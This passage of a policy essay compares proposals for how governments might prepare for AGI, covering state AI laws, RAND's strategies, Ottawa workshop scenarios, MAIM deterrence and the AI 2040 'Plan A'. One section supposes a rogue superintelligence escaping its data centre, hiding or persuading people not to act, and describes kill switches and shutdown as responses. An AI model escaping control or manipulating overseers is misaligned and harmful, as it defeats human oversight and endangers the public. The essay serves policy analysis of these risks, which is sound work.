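Arguably, a strategy's silence on AGI is harmless because laws and safety institutes already address the risks. Unlike most strategies, laws bind companies, and the state laws apply whether or not anyone agrees that a model is AGI. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three state laws a de facto national standard because the leading developers operate in all three states. Britain's AI Security Institute warned the prime minister about self-improving AI even though the national AI plan did not instruct it to.

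The argument is strong for accidents. A company whose model killed somebody would have to tell officials quickly, and would face legal risk if it tried to hide the death. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes how information about AI's risks has come mainly from the companies themselves, and the laws also improve on that situation.

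Coverage under existing rules is much weaker for the case at Anthropic, where nothing has gone wrong yet. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the material it redacted. Congress would not need a subpoena if an existing rule gave lawmakers that material.

Federal law could also weaken the state laws. California's law does not apply where federal law overrides it. Federal requirements that are at least as strict could replace some of Illinois's own, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Replacing state rules with equally good federal ones would do no harm, but a federal law that overrode the state rules without replacing them would leave the country with only the voluntary measures.

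The largest gap is that the state officials who handle these reports could not order a developer to pause, even if every report arrived on time. No law makes a federal official responsible for deciding whether a developer must pause, either. Suppose Anthropic tells California in February 2027 that its models now do most of its research and that it is no longer sure it understands the results. An emergency services official reads the confidential summary and agrees that the situation is dangerous. The official can look for a breach of Anthropic's own framework and ask the attorney general to seek a fine of up to $1 million. New York's financial regulator receives a similar summary and can pass it to that state's attorney general, who can seek a similar fine.

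## What would a strategy that planned for AGI contain?

A government that planned for AGI would have to settle who watches for it, what triggers action, what officials may then do, and how to deal with rival states. None of the government documents described so far settles all four, so the fullest answers come from researchers. They agree on many practical measures but disagree sharply about rival states. One group would threaten to sabotage a rival's project, while another would negotiate a delay of superintelligence until 2040.

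### RAND's six strategies

Mazarr and Agachi, the RAND researchers who do not count America's AI Action Plan as a full national strategy, surveyed existing AI strategies and described six types that the United States could follow. The list below relies on Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, a summary written by ChatGPT, so RAND's own wording may differ:

- **Technology leadership.** Keep the best models, chips and computing power in American hands.
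- **Diffusion at home.** Bring AI into every sector, because countries have historically gained more from using inventions than from making them.
- **Global networks.** Make American chips, cloud services and data centres indispensable to other countries.
- **Domestic safety.** License models, build safety institutions and prepare a rapid response to disasters.
- **Benefits for Americans.** Improve jobs, health care and education, so that the public keeps its trust in AI.
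- **Benefits for the world.** Win support abroad by using AI for development, health and the climate.

The AI Action Plan pursues technology leadership, diffusion and global networks, but contains much less of the safety strategy. Of these, only the safety strategy would give officials a way to respond if a dangerous model appeared.

The same summary lists nine challenges for a national strategy. A government must decide what it wants, prepare for AI progress to either stall or accelerate sharply, and recognize that a better model does not by itself make a country successful. It has to work through companies it does not control and with agencies that are slow and short of experts. It also has to consider radical social change, other new technologies such as biotechnology, shifting alliances, and the kind of society it hopes to have afterwards.

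A strategy that tries to prepare for every future may commit the government to nothing. To avoid this, according to the summary, RAND recommends that a government keep its goals fixed and continue to adjust its methods. This works only if officials decide in advance what evidence would make them change course, because otherwise they can put off acting and call the delay adaptation.

Mazarr and Agachi end with several "no-regret" steps, which are worth taking however AI develops. RAND's February 2026 newsletter, *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power*, reports that Mazarr has also listed steps that make a society more competitive, including building AI expertise in government, teaching AI skills widely and cutting bureaucracy. All of these would help a country use AI, but expertise in government would help most in an AGI emergency.

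### The Ottawa workshop

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a day to discuss how AI might affect national security by 2030. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, hosted the meeting with the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Regardless of what Canada's published strategy says, part of its government was therefore taking AGI seriously by early 2025.

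Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, explain how they built the scenarios. They combined five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers (many, two or one), which gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 possible futures. They chose five, favouring extreme ones because planners usually neglect them:

- **AI Stall.** AI barely improves after 2026 but spreads everywhere. The main dangers are misuse and lost jobs.
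- **Precarious Precipice.** AI outperforms people at more and more computer work but lacks a few abilities it would need for AGI. Nobody knows whether the next breakthrough will supply them.
- **Hypercompetition.** Two or more companies or states each control a superintelligence, and may go to war.
- **Hyperpower.** A single company or state controls the only superintelligence, and may become a tyrant.
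- **Rogue ASI.** Nobody controls the superintelligence ("ASI" is short for artificial superintelligence), and it may destroy humanity.

All five also cover what comes after AGI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect the AGI stage to be brief, because whoever built one AGI could run many fast copies of it and soon reach superintelligence. If they are right, a government that waited for AGI before acting would have almost no time left before superintelligence.

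Their main finding is that governments must prepare for the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years. They argue that even a 5% chance would make it irresponsible to have no plan, though they do not forecast that either will arrive by then.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide their proposals into "no regrets" measures, which would be useful in most scenarios, and "necessary bets", which are aimed at a single scenario. The no-regrets measures include monitoring AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers, strengthening cyber defences, limiting access to tools for making biological material, and storing essential knowledge where it would survive an internet shutdown. The bets include "kill switches" and the ability to prevent anyone from creating superintelligence until there is enough evidence that people can control it. Governments would normally prepare such bets and wait, but Cass-Beggs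 and da Mota may want governments to carry out both kinds as soon as possible, because events could move too fast for that. They call the cost "relatively modest".

However, some of the bets contradict each other. For a stall, the report recommends removing regulations to speed up adoption, but for the precipice it recommends international limits on how much of society AI may automate. A government could draft both policies but carry out only one. A limit on automation could also be very expensive, and the report doesn't estimate the cost. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call their findings preliminary. They deliberately ignored political feasibility, since crises such as COVID-19 have made previously unthinkable policies acceptable within weeks.

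Cass-Beggs and da Mota give an unusually concrete emergency plan for a rogue superintelligence. Governments would isolate or destroy the data centre that houses it. If it had already escaped, they would shut down the internet and every computer it might have reached. But such a system might hide, or persuade people not to act, so Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider prevention far safer. Workshop participants also warned that destroying electronics worldwide would cause mass starvation.

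### How AGI could strengthen or weaken a state

A strategy that planned for AGI would need a "theory of victory", meaning an account of how better AI will lead to something the state wants. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that winning the AI race guarantees no economic, social or military benefit. Many governments nonetheless assume that the country with the best AI will be the most powerful. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, offers a framework for how the United States or China might lose power and influence as well as gain them.

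The Ottawa scenarios describe both gains and losses from AGI. It could multiply a country's research and production. It could also help an army find the mobile nuclear weapons that a rival relies on for retaliation, but the rival might then strike first. A state that adopts AI too slowly falls behind, but adopting it too fast may leave the state dependent on systems that all fail together. A company with a superintelligence could come to dominate its own government, or a small faction could use one to seize power. Thieves who copied the model's weights could erase the leader's advantage overnight.

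However, a large enough lead in AI might make up for using it badly. Cass-Beggs and da Mota write that anyone who controlled a superintelligence would have "effective omnipotence" over anyone who did not. Some of their participants doubted this, because many problems persist for lack of political will and a superintelligence would still need energy and supplies. CSET's caution is most convincing for the years before such a system exists, when governments can still plan.

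### Deterrence through sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang assume that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence. States would therefore threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, an arrangement called "mutually assured AI malfunction" (MAIM). A state might first hack the data centre where a rival was training its AI, and then bomb it if that failed. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) compares MAIM with nuclear deterrence.

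Hendrycks and his co-authors would also keep AI chips away from terrorists, which requires knowing where the best chips are. To stop sabotage from turning into war, they want states to announce how they would respond to each kind of act, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what happens inside them.

These measures partly answer the most obvious objection, that nobody could tell when to attack. Unlike a nuclear test, a bid for dominance may be mistaken for an ordinary training run. Inspections would help if they showed how much of the research was being done by AI systems, but they would help less against a project that advanced through better methods on ordinary-looking computers.

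MAIM also requires data centres to remain easy to damage. Another RAND proposal, Frelinger and Mueller's (2026) *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would deter conflict by making the AI industry, including its data centres, more resilient. A country that can withstand an attack or a rival's breakthrough has less reason to panic. Both proposals draw on the Cold War, but a state cannot fully follow both. The UAE's idea of putting data centres inside mountains, for example, would suit the rideout strategy but undermine MAIM.

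The threat of sabotage also doesn't prepare a state to handle accidents at its own companies. China's threats might slow an American laboratory's project, but if the laboratory still lost control of a model by accident, American officials would need their own plan for responding.

### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a year-by-year scenario in which governments delay superintelligence. Its six authors, who include Daniel Kokotajlo, recommend the policies in it, which they call Plan A, but do not predict that anyone will adopt them. They expect companies to build AI smarter than people within one to ten years. If the race continues, they think that people will lose control or that a tiny group will control the world's only superintelligences. hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, and Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise an interview with Kokotajlo for the podcast 80,000 Hours, describe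 the main steps:

1. The United States and China agree to avoid a race, which happens in 2029 in the scenario, and other countries join. Each declares its AI computers.
2. Everyone temporarily stops training new models. Existing models can still serve customers.
3. After long negotiations, training resumes under "total research transparency". Developers publish their training methods and alignment techniques, though data centres that serve customers stay private.
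4. Companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, so no project has an overwhelming advantage.
5. Rules against rapid, automated AI research keep progress slow, and superintelligence arrives around 2040.

Each country in the deal would regulate its own companies while the others checked compliance. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that the first monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions. If the deal collapsed, the parties would destroy the computers built since it began. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, one method is a kill switch controlled by the rival. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this a version of MAIM. The main difference is that the parties agree beforehand on what they may destroy.

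Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that the world would keep building computers during the delay. Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and 10,000-fold by 2040. If the deal failed late, a new race could go much faster than one today. Plan A's answer is to destroy the new computers, which would remove most of this danger if both sides did it promptly. But nobody could destroy the published research, so the race would restart with better methods.

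*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for having no procedure to decide which uses of computing to allow. One of the plan's authors replied in a comment that they would welcome a better design, and that even a loose arrangement with shared research would be better than the present situation. That is probably true, but the parties would soon need to settle disputes. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that somebody has to decide whether missing computing power is an accounting error or a secret project. *Additional research for Plan A* expresses great uncertainty about secret projects.

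A more basic problem is that China might refuse. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the plan predicts the Communist Party will change its position once it understands the stakes. Friedman answers that the party's leaders might fully understand them and still prefer weaker AI that they control. China's five-year plan supports him, since its strongest promises are about making chips domestically. The United States might refuse too, because Trump opposes robust regulation and his science adviser has argued against new international institutions.

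Other critics fear that tracking AI chips would create a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that it would not. If 99% of the relevant computing power really is in large data centres, governments could inspect those and leave people's laptops alone.

### The proposals compared

This table leaves out frameworks for analysing power, such as CNAS's, because they do not assign duties. It includes only one of RAND's six strategies, the one for domestic safety.

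| Proposal | Who watches | What triggers action | What the state may do | How it deals with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's safety strategy | Safety institutions | Not given in the summary | Refuse a licence; send a response team | Hopes that they follow American rules |
| Ottawa scenarios | International monitors, incident reports and whistleblowers | Ability thresholds that scientists define | Refuse permission; isolate a data centre; shut down networks | Agreements, which smaller states can start drafting |
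| MAIM | Spies, helped by openness about data centres | A rival's bid for dominance | Sabotage the project, in announced stages | Threats |
| Plan A | Every party to the deal | Rapid automated AI research, or a breach of the deal | Stop training; destroy new computers | A US–China deal that others join |

The triggers are the weakest part. Workshop participants in Ottawa asked for objective measures, each with a response attached, but did not choose any. MAIM's trigger depends on a rival's intentions, which are hard to measure. Plan A has the best trigger because inspectors can estimate how much AI is speeding up research, as METR did at Anthropic.

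Officials' powers are mostly too drastic to use in response to an early warning. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, notes that two of America's most capable models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June because of the US government. Officials who can only do nothing or shut everything down will probably hesitate when the evidence is ambiguous. They need smaller steps, such as ordering extra tests or imposing the waiting period that Amodei proposed.

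### What governments could do without agreeing on a date

Most of these proposals share several measures that would be worth having whether AGI came in 2027 or 2047:

- **Early warning.** A national office would collect incident reports, test results and information about large computing centres. IFP, an American think tank, also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring AI computing that do not depend on other countries' consent.
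- **Rehearsed decisions.** The government would choose its triggers in advance, name the official who must respond to each, and practise. RAND has already run 26 "Day After AGI" games about severe economic disruption. Sytsma (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, collects the capabilities and playbooks that players thought they would need.
- **Resilience.** Hospitals, banks and power grids would need better cyber defences and a way to work offline. Brian Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that the value of AI to a country depends on what remains after accidents and misuse, so these defences would pay off even if progress stopped.
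- **Ways to check a promise.** Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds that research now would make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to security, though AI in weapons would remain hard to verify. IFP proposes building one fully verifiable data centre as a demonstration. Domestic auditors could use the same tools without any treaty.
- **Contact with rivals.** Deterrence and agreements both require governments to explain what they fear and what they would do about it. A direct line between officials would also help if a model escaped across a border.

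None of these measures gives anyone the power to stop a company, which would take a law in most countries. Such a law would be the hardest measure to agree on, but a legislature could make it narrow. A named official could order a short pause once automated research passed a published threshold, and would need a court or cabinet to extend it. If Anthropic then reported that its models did most of its research and that it no longer understood the results, the official could stop that work the same day and send in testers. She could also tell her counterpart in China what had happened before he learned of it from his intelligence services.
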